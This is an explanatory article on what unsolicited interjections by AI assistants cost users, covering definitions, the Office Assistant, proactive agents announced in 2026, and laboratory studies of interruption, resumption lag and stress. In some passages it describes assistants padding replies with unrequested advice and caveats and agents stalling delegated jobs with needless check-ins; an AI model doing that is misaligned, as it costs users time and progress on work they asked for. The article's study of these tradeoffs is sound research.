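# The cost of unsolicited assistant interjections to users' task flow and goal progress

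## What counts as an unsolicited interjection?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often tell users things they did not ask about. They add advice and warnings to an answer, end it with an offer of more help, or send a message while the user is busy with something else. Some of these additions are useful, occasionally more useful than the answer itself, but all of them take attention, and some set back the user's work. Psychologists and software researchers have measured such disruption for decades, mostly by interrupting people in experiments. Studies of people working with AI assistants are much newer.

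Suppose a programmer runs a small web shop whose site crashes whenever a customer leaves the phone number blank. She pastes the faulty function into an assistant and asks how to stop the crash. The assistant replies with a two-line fix, followed by a paragraph on how to name variables, a warning that a different line might let an attacker tamper with her customer database, and an offer to write tests for the whole file.

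The paragraph on variable names gives her more to read and doesn't help fix the crash. The warning could matter more than the crash if attackers can reach that line. The offer is only one sentence long, but she has to decide whether to accept it, and if she does, she starts a second task before checking the first.

### Terms

An *interjection* is anything an assistant says or shows that the user did not ask for, whether during the user's own work or inside a requested reply. It can be useful, like a warning that keeps the user from losing a database, or useless, like a pointless tip. An interjection the user did not need is a *false alarm*.

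People rarely spell out everything they want, so a sentence can be part of the answer even if the user didn't explicitly ask for it. If the programmer's fix works only after she restarts the server, the sentence about restarting is part of the fix. A reasonable test is whether what she asked for would still work without the sentence.

Standing instructions also count as requests. Anthropic's *Release notes* for July 2026 announce optional break reminders for Claude, and someone who switches them on has asked for them, even if a reminder is unwelcome when it arrives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a beta feature of the coding tool Codex that, since October 2026, has suggested the user's next message in the message box. The user presses Tab to accept the suggestion, nothing is sent automatically, and a setting turns the feature off. But the feature is on by default, so the first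 suggestions arrive without a request.

An *interruption* is an event that makes a person suspend a task they intend to resume. Many interruptions, such as phone calls, have nothing to do with assistants. An assistant can also interject without interrupting, and often does, because a person who is already reading its reply suspends nothing by reading one more line. Some of the time lost to an interruption comes after it ends, in the delay before the person's first action back on the task. Psychologists call this delay the resumption lag.

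The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used *flow* to mean a state of full absorption in a task, with clear goals and a sense of control. Much ordinary work is done without flow. Someone who isn't in flow while filling in an expense form can still lose two minutes to a pop-up, so measuring lost time is not the same as measuring lost flow.

*Goal progress* is how far a person has moved toward the outcome they wanted, for the time and effort they have spent. It is hard to measure when a person wants more than one outcome. The programmer wants the crash fixed by noon, but presumably she also wants a secure shop. The security warning is a detour from fixing the crash, but it may be the most valuable part of the reply if her goal includes security. Much of the disagreement about how freely assistants should volunteer information is about which goal to measure against. Experiments tend to score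 the narrower goal because the experimenter sets the task and can time it, which biases their results somewhat against interjections whose benefit arrives later.

The remaining terms come from how developers train assistants. *Preference data* are records of which of two or more replies a person or a model judged better. Developers use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts which replies a judge will prefer, and then adjust the assistant toward replies that the reward model scores highly. A judge who compares the two-line fix with the fuller reply reads both but doesn't have to repair the web shop. The record of that comparison includes the judge's preference but no information about how the programmer's work went.

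### Where interjections arrive and what they contain

An interjection can appear while people are doing their own work, in a reply they requested, or as a stop in work they have delegated to an *agent*, an assistant that carries out a multi-step job by itself. Its content also varies. *Advice* is a suggestion about how to do something better or what else to do. A *check-in* is a message in which the assistant stops to ask, confirm or report before it continues. A *caveat* is a warning, disclaimer or qualification that the user did not request. The programmer's reply contained advice about names, a caveat about the database, and a check-in about tests.

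| Where it arrives | Advice | Check-in | Caveat | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the user's own work | The editor proposes a tidier version of a line she is still typing | A pop-up asks whether she wants help | A banner warns that the open file contains a password | A suspended task |
| Inside a requested reply | A paragraph on variable names follows the fix | The reply ends by asking whether to write tests | The reply warns about an unrelated line | Extra reading |
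| As a stop in delegated work | The agent halts to recommend a different design | The agent asks which date format she prefers | The agent warns that a step may delete data, and waits | A stalled job |

The harms in the last column arise in different ways. When a pop-up appears while the programmer is tracing a bug, she has to drop what she was holding in mind and rebuild it later. The pop-up may take three seconds to read, but the rebuilding may take much longer, so the length of the message is a poor guide to how much it disrupts her work.

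Inside a reply, length is a better guide, because the user is already reading what the assistant wrote. Extra text takes her time to read and effort to work out which part is the fix. Psychologists who study learning call this kind of effort *extraneous load* because it comes from how the information is presented, not from the task itself. She can also skim, unlike someone facing a pop-up that covers the screen.

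When an agent stops delegated work to ask a question, the length of the delay depends mostly on where the user is. Suppose a user gives an agent an hour-long job and goes to lunch. Five minutes in, the agent stops to ask about the date format. She doesn't see the question until she gets back, and fifty-five minutes of work still remain. If she had been watching the screen, she could have answered in ten seconds, with almost no delay.

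A finding or remedy for one kind of interjection may not apply to another. Delaying a pop-up by two minutes may spare the user the interruption altogether. The same delay doesn't make a paragraph of style advice any quicker to read, and if the assistant needs an answer before it can continue a job, delaying the question prolongs the wait. Most experiments on interruption pull people away from a task they are working on. If people in such an experiment need several seconds to find their place again, that is little reason to expect the same loss in a reader who skims past a disclaimer.

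These settings overlap, though. Someone who turns from the editor to a chat window while still working out a bug can lose their train of thought reading a long reply, much as they would with a pop-up. An agent that stalls and then sends a notification to the user's phone adds an interruption to the delay. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has also been able since October 2026 to begin an answer and add further findings without another prompt, so new text can arrive after the reader has started acting on the first part. Applying a result from one setting to another therefore requires showing that the mechanism is present in both.

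*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) instead divides what a coding agent might do at any moment into four actions: notify the developer, ask a question, prepare a draft, or stay silent. This scheme usefully includes silence as a choice, but it groups warnings and tips together as notifications, and people may well react differently to the two.

Bui and Evangelopoulos also observe that research on proactive software has run in two streams. Some researchers build systems that anticipate useful tasks and suggest them, while others build systems that ask before acting on an unclear request. They say that work in the first stream mainly tests notifications and drafts, and work in the second mainly tests questions and silence. The evidence on advice and check-ins therefore comes largely from different studies with different measures, which is another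 reason to treat advice and check-ins separately.

### The Office Assistant

Software offered unsolicited help long before language models existed. Microsoft's Office 97 included the Office Assistant, an animated character that popped up with tips based on what people did in Word or Excel. The default character was a paperclip, nicknamed Clippy. When someone typed a greeting such as "Dear" at the top of a page, it displayed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter and offering help.

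The Office Assistant grew out of Lumiere, a prototype that Eric Horvitz and colleagues built at Microsoft Research. Lumiere estimated how likely a person was to need help, based on what they already knew and on signs such as a long pause or a search through the menus. The Assistant that Microsoft shipped used statistical models to interpret typed questions, but it volunteered tips according to simpler rules based on a few recent actions. These rules kept no lasting profile of the user's skill, so someone who had written letters for twenty years got the same offer of help as a newcomer.

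Many users disliked the Office Assistant. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001, with an advertising campaign that mocked its paperclip character, and dropped it from Office 2007.

Users rejected Clippy, whose triggers took almost no account of who they were or how busy they were. People often cite this as proof that users do not want help they have not requested, but one failed implementation is too little evidence for that. Clippy's withdrawal also does not show how much work anyone lost to it. Its history does show that a company can ship an assistant that interrupts people on weak evidence of need, and take years to remove it. Microsoft now advises designers of AI systems to time interruptions according to the user's current task and environment, and to let users set what the system monitors and how it behaves.

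### Proactive assistants in autumn 2026

A *proactive assistant* is one that starts an exchange or offers help without a request. Bui and Evangelopoulos distinguish proactivity, which is deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt, from autonomy, which is the ability to act without supervision. An agent that works for six hours on a job its user assigned is autonomous. If it then writes to the user about an unrelated problem it has noticed, it is also proactive.

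For most of their history, chatbots waited for a question. OpenAI moved away from that in September 2025 with a preview of ChatGPT Pulse, a feature that researches topics on its own and delivers updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (OpenAI, 2025) argued that an assistant which only answers is limited by what people know to ask for and always leaves the next step to them. This is a serious argument for interjections, and it applies to the programmer, who did not ask about the hole in her database code because she did not know it was there.

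A year later, the large developers were selling assistants built around the idea. Meta introduced Muse in September 2026, first in the United States, as a personal agent that people message as they would a friend. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises "unprompted" suggestions. For example, Muse can turn a saved Instagram recipe video into a grocery list or propose a menu for a user's dinner party. It also keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or buying something.

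OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works on its user's goals between conversations. At the end of October, OpenAI began letting dots text Pro subscribers in the United States on their own initiative, with updates that "may be relevant". On 2 December, it extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. Anthropic released Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, on 21 October as a research preview for its Pro and Max subscribers.

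These products can fit more than one row of the table. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The message arrives in the middle of whatever the user is doing, so it can interrupt. It also contains a question, which delays the refund until the user answers. A study that measured only the interruption, the delay or the $300 benefit would miss the other two.

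Some of these messages are justified. Few people would want an agent to spend their money without telling them, and Meta presents Muse's check-ins before purchases and emails as part of keeping the person in control. Suggestions have no such built-in justification and are worthwhile only if they are useful when they arrive. In its launch announcement, Meta explains the permissions and safeguards at some length, but not how Muse decides when to make a suggestion and when to hold one back.

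Documentation for coding agents has the same gap. Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, reviewed public material on five deployed products, including GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Google's Jules and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines. All five could show messages to a developer who had not opened a separate tool. The pair found no documentation that any of them estimates how disruptive an interruption would be, as Horvitz had proposed in 1999, or treats silence as a choice. The companies may do more than they publish, and the comparison did not cover Muse, dots or Duet. The pair also found that some products outside software development adapt to feedback or to whether the user is present, so they think developers could borrow the missing judgment from existing designs.

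## Why is it hard to resume a task after a brief interruption?

Psychologists attribute the difficulty of resuming an interrupted task mainly to memory. The person has to recall what she was about to do, and whatever she has thought about since makes that harder.

### The stages of an interruption

Trafton and Monk divide an interruption into stages in *Task Interruptions*. Suppose the programmer with the web shop is tracing her phone-number bug when her phone buzzes with a message from an assistant. The buzz is the alert. The *interruption lag* is the time between the alert and when she turns to the message, during which she may finish typing a line. Reading and answering the message is the secondary task, although it may matter more than the bug. The *resumption lag* begins when she puts the phone down.

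A user can prepare to resume a task during the interruption lag, the time between noticing an interruption and attending to it. Trafton (2003) notes that office workers tend to reach a logical stopping point before they attend to an interruption. Trafton and Monk describe an experiment in which some participants had a chance to rehearse before the interruption began. They mostly rehearsed what they would do next, and less often what they had just done, and they resumed more easily than participants who had no such chance. Trafton and Monk advise anyone who is interrupted to spend two seconds rehearsing. A user can do this when a phone buzzes, but not when a panel opens on top of her code, which also hides the line she was looking at.

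The resumption lag measures only the time to the first action, so it can miss later delays. The programmer might click back into her editor within a second and then spend two minutes working out why she had suspected that function. The lag can also overstate the total delay. Trafton and Monk report that people copying odd numbers from a list took longer over the first step after an interruption, but were then briefly faster than people who had not been interrupted.

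### Memory for goals

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) treats goals as ordinary memories, which fade and get confused with one another. Psychologists had commonly modeled goals as a stack, in which a new goal goes on top and the one underneath stays exactly as the person left it until the new goal is finished. If goals worked that way, people would never have trouble remembering where they were after an interruption.

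In Altmann and Trafton's model, every goal has a level of *activation*, which is roughly how readily it comes to mind. When a person tries to recall what she is doing, she remembers whichever goal is most active at that moment. Old goals fade gradually, so one of them may come to mind instead of the current goal. The expected activation of the most active old goal is called the *interference level*. Before a new goal can guide what she does, she has to raise its activation above this level, which takes a second or two of concentrated attention. The new goal then starts to fade as she works, which is useful because otherwise it would keep coming to mind after she had finished with it.

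The paper gives activation as

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

where *m* is the goal's activation, *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved it from memory, and *T* is its age in seconds. The equation is a simplified version of one in ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. Altmann and Trafton assume that someone who is concentrating on a goal can retrieve it once every tenth of a second.

Suppose the programmer concentrates for 1.5 seconds on the goal of checking what her function does with an empty phone number. She has retrieved the goal 15 times, and its activation is ln(15/√1.5), or 2.51. The assistant's message arrives and she stops thinking about the goal, so *n* stays at 15 while *T* grows. After 10 seconds away, *T* is 11.5 and activation has fallen to ln(15/√11.5), or 1.49. After 60 seconds, *T* is 61.5 and activation is 0.65. Activation falls by 1.02 in the first ten seconds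 and by only 0.84 in the next fifty.

Whether 1.49 is enough depends on how active the competing goals are. In the puzzle that Altmann and Trafton studied, people formed a new goal about every seven seconds. If they spend 1.5 seconds on each, the paper's formula puts the interference level at about 1.86, so a goal left alone for ten seconds has already fallen below it. Activation fluctuates at random, so that goal may still come to mind, but some other goal is more likely to. Spending longer on every goal doesn't solve the problem, because it strengthens the old goals as well as the new ones. At three seconds each, a new goal's peak lead over the interference level shrinks from about 0.65 to 0.30.

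A person can keep a suspended goal active by rehearsing it, which raises *n*. Otherwise she needs a cue, such as a half-typed variable name, that adds activation when she notices it. The cue works only if she had it in mind together with the goal before she left and it is still there when she returns. It may also need to be conspicuous. In an experiment Trafton and Monk describe, a large red arrow helped people resume, but a cursor marking their last action was no better than no cue. The arrow's benefit was much smaller by the last of three 20-minute sessions, as people got better at resuming without it.

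Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a pile of disks between pegs, shifting small disks to free larger ones. According to the model, players should spend one to two seconds strengthening each goal. They took 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that required planning, which allows for that strengthening plus some time to work out the next goal. This is fairly weak evidence, because the predicted range is wide and nobody interrupted the players. Altmann and Trafton proposed their account of interruptions for later research, and their examples included a "software assistant" that takes over the keyboard while someone is planning a document. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extended the model to how people remember to do something later.

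### Losing one's place

How short can an interruption be and still do harm? Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, published in 2014, put this question to 300 students at Michigan State University. The students repeatedly worked through seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At each step they saw a letter and a digit and answered a question with two possible answers:

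- **U**: is one character underlined, or italic?
- **N**: is the letter near the start of the alphabet, or far from it?
- **R**: is one character red, or yellow?
- **A**: is one character above the box on the screen, or below it?
- **V**: is the letter a vowel, or a consonant?
- **E**: is the digit even, or odd?
- **L**: is the digit less than five, or more?

Students could answer any of the seven questions from any display, and nothing on the screen showed which one was due. Each answer had its own key. A student who pressed the key for "vowel" when the color question was due had lost her place, which the researchers called a sequence error, whereas a student who pressed "red" for a yellow character was at the right step but had answered wrongly.

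Every six steps on average, a short string of characters replaced the display, and the student had to type it before going on. The interruption lasted an average of 4.4 seconds for the 200 students who typed four characters and 2.8 seconds for the other 100, who typed two letters.

Students made sequence errors 5.8 percent of the time on the first step after the longer interruptions, compared with 1.8 percent on later steps. After the shorter interruptions, the rates were 4.3 and 2.0 percent. The effect was gone by the second step. Students did not give more wrong answers to the right question, so the interruptions had not made them careless in general. The interruptions also did not slow students much. Correct first steps took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after the longer interruptions, and no longer than usual after the shorter ones. Altmann and colleagues conclude that people may return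 to a task without obvious hesitation but be more likely to resume at the wrong point.

Here, tripling the error rate means about one extra misplaced step for every 25 interruptions. That would be alarming in a pilot's checklist but would hardly matter in a draft email, where the writer can see and fix a repeated sentence.

Fading alone cannot explain these errors. The shorter interruptions lasted about as long as a single UNRAVEL step, yet students lost their place less often after simply spending 2.8 seconds on a step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to the current step normally helps activate the next one, and that typing the letters stops this by moving attention elsewhere.

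A follow-up supports the idea that the second task causes the harm. In *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, Altmann and Trafton (2015) had 150 people do the UNRAVEL task and inserted one-second blank pauses at random between steps. The pauses made people more accurate at keeping their place. Time away from the task therefore isn't always harmful, and waiting a second for an assistant's reply may be less disruptive than spending a second dismissing its pop-up. Most participants said they had kept their place during the typing interruptions by rehearsing. About half rehearsed the step they had just done, and half the next one.

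*Skilled workers more prone to mistakes when interrupted* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports two Michigan State psychologists' finding that experienced workers in some occupations could be at greater risk of errors after an interruption. They work faster, so their memories of recent steps are closer together in time and easier to mix up. Practice at resuming a task seems to help more. Trafton and Monk describe a study in which everyone had the same training on the main task, but interruptions became less disruptive only for people who had practiced resuming it.

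### How long and how demanding

The memory-for-goals model implies that a task should be harder to resume after a longer interruption. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested this in three experiments. Students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons to set a show's start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the recorder vanished and they had to switch to another task, usually following a moving airplane symbol with the mouse. The researchers measured how long students took to make their first click after the recorder came back.

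In the first experiment, 12 students faced interruptions of 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their resumption lag averaged 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without interruptions, so each interruption added about 0.6 seconds on top of its own length. The lag grew by about 0.03 seconds for each extra second of interruption.

The second experiment, with 11 usable participants, extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. The lag rose quickly at first and then flattened out, much as activation does in reverse. Monk and colleagues fitted the averages with the curve

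resumption lag = 1.032 + 0.189 × ln(length of interruption)

with both times in seconds. By this curve, a 10-second interruption leads to a lag of 1.47 seconds and a 60-second interruption to one of 1.81 seconds. Each doubling of the interruption adds only 0.13 seconds. The curve fits very closely, though it had just six averages to match, and the researchers found no reliable difference between interruptions of 38 and 58 seconds.

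The flattening helps explain why several earlier studies had found no effect of duration. In 1989 the psychologists Tony Gillie and Donald Broadbent had people collect objects from a memorized list in a computer game, and interrupted them with arithmetic for 30 seconds in one experiment and 2.75 minutes in another. Performance did not suffer in either experiment, and they concluded that length alone does not determine whether an interruption is disruptive. But they compared overall task times and error rates before and after the interruption, and a delay of a second or so is hard to detect in such totals. Both interruptions were also long enough for most of the fading to occur. Even if Monk and colleagues' curve held for several minutes, which their data cannot show, the resumption lags after the two interruptions would differ by only about a third of a second.

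Hodgetts and Jones had already avoided both problems and found the effect. They interrupted people for 6 or 18 seconds during the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi, and timed the next move. People took longer to make that move after the longer interruption. They also took longer after a more complex one, which suggests that the passage of time does not fully explain the delay.

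In their third experiment, Monk and colleagues varied both the length and the difficulty of the interruption. They divided 36 students into three groups. During the interruption, one group saw a blank screen, another followed the airplane, and the third heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and judged whether it came before or after the previous letter in the alphabet. The letter task forced students to keep updating what they remembered.

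| What students did during the interruption | Average resumption lag | Added lag per extra second away | Resumed with the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at a blank screen | 1.32 s | 0.011 s | 2% |
| Followed the airplane | 1.61 s | 0.013 s | 1% |
| Compared spoken letters | 1.79 s | 0.039 s | 6% |

The researchers' explanation is that the letter task prevented students from rehearsing the goal, so their memory of it faded. This is plausible, but they inferred the rehearsal from the results rather than observing it. The airplane group's results are also puzzling, because its lag grew less than half as fast as in the first two experiments and the growth was no longer statistically reliable. With only 12 students in each group, the ranking of the three averages is more reliable than the estimates of how fast the lags grew.

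These results suggest that shortening an assistant's message does little to help users resume their task faster. Cutting a one-minute message to 30 seconds saves half a minute of reading but reduces resumption lag by only about 0.13 seconds. A message that makes the user compare options or do arithmetic may be harder to recover from than an equally long one that the user only has to look at.

### The problem-state account

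Jelmer Borst, Niels Taatgen and Hedderik van Rijn proposed another explanation in *What makes interruptions disruptive?* (2015). A *problem state* is temporary information that a task requires but the screen doesn't show, such as the digit to carry in a sum. In their account, people can keep only one problem state ready for use at a time. If the programmer is keeping a variable's value in mind and a message asks her to compare two delivery dates, the dates replace the value. It moves into ordinary memory, and she has to retrieve it later.

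The problem-state account overlaps with memory for goals, because the displaced information fades during the interruption. But in the memory-for-goals model, any goal fades when the person stops rehearsing it, while in the problem-state account, an interruption should do little damage unless both tasks need the single slot. A long but undemanding interruption should therefore cause fairly little disruption, and so should one that arrives at a breakpoint, when the person has little to hold in mind. Borst and colleagues ran two experiments and found that demands on the slot helped predict how disruptive an interruption was.

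The older experiments partly support both accounts. Comparing spoken letters requires a problem state, since the listener must remember the previous letter, and it was the most disruptive of Monk and colleagues' three interruptions. Following an airplane requires hardly any, and in the third experiment the lag after it barely grew with time. Both results fit the problem-state account. But in the first two experiments the lag after the same airplane task grew clearly with time, and in the third it grew a little even after a blank screen, when there was nothing to do. Steady fading explains these increases better. The two-letter interruptions in the UNRAVEL study also fit poorly with a strict single-slot account, because sequence errors doubled even though the letters stayed on the screen while students typed them, which left little to remember.

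Both processes are probably at work. *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection* (Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann, 2015) presents a computer model that combines similar ideas. An interrupting task takes over the model's limited short-term storage, while the memory of the last UNRAVEL step fades unless the model rehearses it occasionally. The model accounted for 87 percent of the variation in average error rates among 300 students who were interrupted for about 13, 22 or 32 seconds. This is good evidence that the combination can produce such errors, but a simpler model might fit the data as well.

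### From the laboratory to writing and programming

Altmann and Trafton include computer programming among the everyday tasks in which people must do steps in order and can skip or repeat one by mistake. Deploying a website fits that description well. A developer who is interrupted just before backing up a database may wrongly remember having done so and go on to change the database. Much other programming fits less well, because the order of the steps is flexible and the developer works it out along the way.

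The UNRAVEL task also leaves out most of what helps people resume real work. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge that it has no visible cues to the person's place, no steps made up of smaller steps, and no errors with worse consequences than others. They left such features out partly because people make too few mistakes in familiar routines for researchers to study. In other researchers' earlier coffee-making experiment, the error rate reached only 4 percent even when interruptions came at the worst moment. Error rates from UNRAVEL are therefore a poor guide to error rates in office work. When Trafton and Monk's colleagues filmed people at work, workers interrupted by a visitor looked back at the screen and could tell roughly what they had been doing.

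Writers have an especially good cue for resuming because their last sentence is still on the page. Connected text may also be easier to remember than an arbitrary sequence. Trafton and Monk describe an experiment in which people reading explanatory texts had to stop partway through to check multiplication problems. Interrupted readers remembered the text as well as uninterrupted ones when they had enough time for each sentence, but the interruptions hurt their memory when they had to hurry. Antti Oulasvirta and Pertti Saariluoma, who ran the experiment, argue that people can move well-understood material into a more durable form of memory within a few seconds. Writers may still lose the argument they were about to make, since it is not yet on the page.

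Real work can also be harder to resume than the laboratory tasks. The students with the video recorder needed to remember only their next click, and the cursor was still where they had left it. A programmer tracing a bug may be keeping track of what four functions do, which explanations she has ruled out, and why she opened the current file. When she returns, she can see the file but has to remember why she opened it. She may press her first key within two seconds, as in the experiments, long before she has recalled the rest. The activation equation doesn't help estimate how long that takes, because according to Trafton and Monk it describes memory reasonably well only up to a few tens of seconds.

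## What do interruptions cost in time, errors, stress and flow?

A resumption lag of a second or two may hardly matter over a morning, because people can make up the time by working faster or less thoroughly. But it may understate the time lost if people drift into other work before returning to the task. Researchers who followed whole tasks and whole working days found other harms, but they disagree about whether interrupted work takes longer.

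### Answering emails with a supervisor on the line

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager at a craft supply company who had just returned from vacation to a full inbox. Each participant answered three batches of 12 emails using a fact sheet about the company's staff, and had an incentive to reply quickly, correctly and politely.

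Participants worked through one batch without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" in another room phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes, and participants had to respond at once. In one of these batches, the supervisor asked about personnel, such as how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, the supervisor asked about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The order of the batches varied from person to person.

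Participants took about a tenth less time to answer the emails when they were interrupted, not counting the time they spent on the supervisor's questions.

| Average | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails | 22.8 min | 20.3 min | 20.6 min |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
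| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1 to 20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.5 |

Mark and colleagues think that people who expect constant interruptions work faster and write less to make up for the time they know they will lose. Writing less probably doesn't explain all the time saved. If the time spent on the emails were proportional to the number of words written, shorter replies would account for about two-thirds of the time saved when the questions were related to the task and under half when they were not. The true shares are probably smaller, because reading an email takes just as long when the reply is short.

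Participants may not have finished sooner in total elapsed time, either. They got a question every two minutes, or about ten per batch, so the time saved would disappear if each question took more than 15 seconds on average to deal with.

The finding on errors is also narrow, because the researchers counted mainly spelling mistakes and typos. A reply that was correctly spelled but left out something useful would probably not have counted as worse. People were also less likely to lose their place than in the UNRAVEL experiment, since a half-written email stays on the screen.

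Time and stress did not differ reliably between the supervisor's questions that were related to the emails and those that weren't. This is surprising, because office workers tend to distinguish the two. A manager in the field study *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) called interruptions about his current work "interactions" and all others "disruptions". But the related questions in the experiment only shared a topic with the emails and didn't help answer them. The result suggests that an assistant's message can do harm even when it is on topic, but it provides little evidence about messages that contain something the user can use.

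The 2008 experiment also looked at personality. People who were more open to new experiences finished the interrupted batches faster, and so did people with a stronger need for structure, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that software should adapt to how much interruption each person tolerates. This result is weak support for that suggestion, because the analysis used only the interrupted batches and did not compare them with the same person's undisturbed batch. These people may simply be quick at email.

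### A jigsaw puzzle that took longer

*Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time* (Conard and Marsh, 2010) found the opposite effect on time. In the study, 110 undergraduates assembled a 100-piece Hello Kitty jigsaw as fast as they could. One group worked undisturbed. In the second group, the experimenter came in after about six minutes, took the student to a different table, and had her search a grid of letters for the names of US states for four minutes. The third group did the same word search in four one-minute visits, with about three minutes of work on the jigsaw between visits. Time spent at the other table did not count toward the jigsaw time.

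The undisturbed students needed 20.1 minutes on average, those interrupted once needed 25.3, and those interrupted four times needed 26.1. Conard and Marsh infer that the total time away from a task matters more than the number of interruptions. Their data suggest that the number matters little, but both interrupted groups spent four minutes away, so the experiment did not test the effect of a longer or shorter absence.

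Five minutes is far longer than the resumption lags of a second or two found in the laboratory. A student who returns to a jigsaw can see which pieces she has placed, but not which ones she has already tried in a gap or where in the pile she last saw a bit of red bow. Rebuilding that knowledge could take minutes. The true loss could also be smaller. Times varied widely within each group, and the figures are compatible with a loss of about two to nine minutes from one interruption. The paper's text describes both interrupted groups as reliably slower, but the markings in its results table support this only for the group with four interruptions.

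The full title of the paper adds that interruptions "don't affect stress, pressure or flow", but its own results show that stress increased. Students rated how stressful the whole process was on a five-point scale. The average was 1.6 for undisturbed students, 2.0 for those with one interruption and 2.2 for those with four. The difference between the first and last groups was statistically reliable. Conard and Marsh play it down because all three averages were low, but low ratings are expected for a children's puzzle, so the increase is more informative than the level. Stress rose by about 0.7 standard deviations with four interruptions, compared with about 0.6 in the email experiment, so the two studies' stress results are much closer than their titles suggest.

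They still disagree on time, and several differences between them could explain it:

- A person answering emails can write shorter ones, but a jigsaw puzzle always has 100 pieces.
- Twelve short emails offer frequent fresh starts, whereas a jigsaw is one long search.
- The supervisor asked quick questions. The word search lasted minutes and used the same kind of visual scanning as the puzzle.
- The email participants knew that the supervisor would keep contacting them, so they could adopt a faster pace from the beginning.

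The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which one matters most. Expecting interruptions is probably not enough on its own to prevent delays, because the students with four interruptions had time to get used to them and were still slow. The freedom to do less probably matters, since the emails did get shorter. If so, an assistant's interruptions may add little time to work a person can trim, such as routine correspondence, and more to work with a fixed end, such as fixing a crash.

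An earlier experiment suggests that interruptions can also make people forget their goal. In *Notification, Disruption, and Memory*, Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz had 16 people search long lists of book titles, sometimes for an exact title and sometimes for a book that matched a short description. During half of the searches, an instant message popped up with an arithmetic problem. These searches took longer, though the comparison may include the time spent on the arithmetic. The clearer evidence is that, when interrupted, people more often pressed a button that reminded them which book they were looking for. Some had evidently forgotten the goal itself, which may be why highlighting their place in the list did not help them.

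### Reported stress and measured stress

Participants in the email task rated their stress after only about 20 minutes of interruptions. Mark and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people would get used to these conditions or feel worse over a full day. The ratings also depend on what people notice and are willing to report.

*Breaking the Flow*, a 2024 study of software engineering, compared self-reported stress with physiological measurements. People interrupted in person reported more stress, but their physiological measurements showed less. One possible reason is that a visit from another person is both annoying and restful. If so, a message from an assistant may annoy users without giving them the same rest.

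The extra 2.5 points of stress in the email experiment are therefore evidence of how people felt, not of strain on their health. That doesn't make the reports wrong, and people who find an interruption unpleasant are worse off even if their pulse stays level.

### Where "23 minutes and 15 seconds" comes from

Articles about concentration often claim that people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a notice on the website of Gloria Mark's university, UC Irvine, credits her with discovering that it takes over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus". Schelenz, writing for the University of California's newsroom, says recovery can take almost half an hour. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) traces the claim, which many websites repeat, to the 2008 email experiment.

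The figure is not in that paper, and it could hardly have come from that experiment, because the supervisor interrupted every two minutes and a whole batch of emails took less than 23 minutes.

Researchers measured how long office workers took to return to interrupted work in fieldwork at companies in Southern California. A researcher sat with each worker for about three days, followed them to meetings, and timed everything they did to the second. The team then sorted these activities into *working spheres*, which are roughly projects: sets of activities that share a purpose, a group of people and a time frame. In 2005, Mark and colleagues reported that 24 workers returned to an interrupted working sphere after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. *The Nature of Managing Multiple Activities in the Workplace* (Gonzalez y Gonzalez, 2006) extended the study to 36 workers at two companies,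 and the average became 23 minutes and 15 seconds. Mark gave this second figure in an interview with Gallup. The slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), repeat it and specify that it covers only work resumed on the same day and leaves out the last hour of the day.

The study measured the time from the interruption until the person returned to the same project. In between, people worked on an average of about two other projects. Suppose a colleague asks the programmer about an invoice. She spends ten minutes on it, then 13 on an email she had been meaning to write, and then returns to her bug without losing any time refocusing. The study would record 23 minutes. If she had returned after one minute but spent the next 20 trying to refocus, it would have recorded one minute.

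The average is also a poor guide to a typical interruption. The standard deviation was almost 54 minutes, more than twice the average, which means a few very long absences raised the average. For example, someone who returns after five minutes nine times and after three hours once averages 22.5 minutes, with about the same spread as in the study.

Multiplying the 23-minute figure by the number of interruptions in a day gives absurd estimates of lost productivity, though some writers do it. Gonzalez y Gonzalez counted about 22 interruptions per person per day, which would take up eight and a half hours at 23 minutes each.

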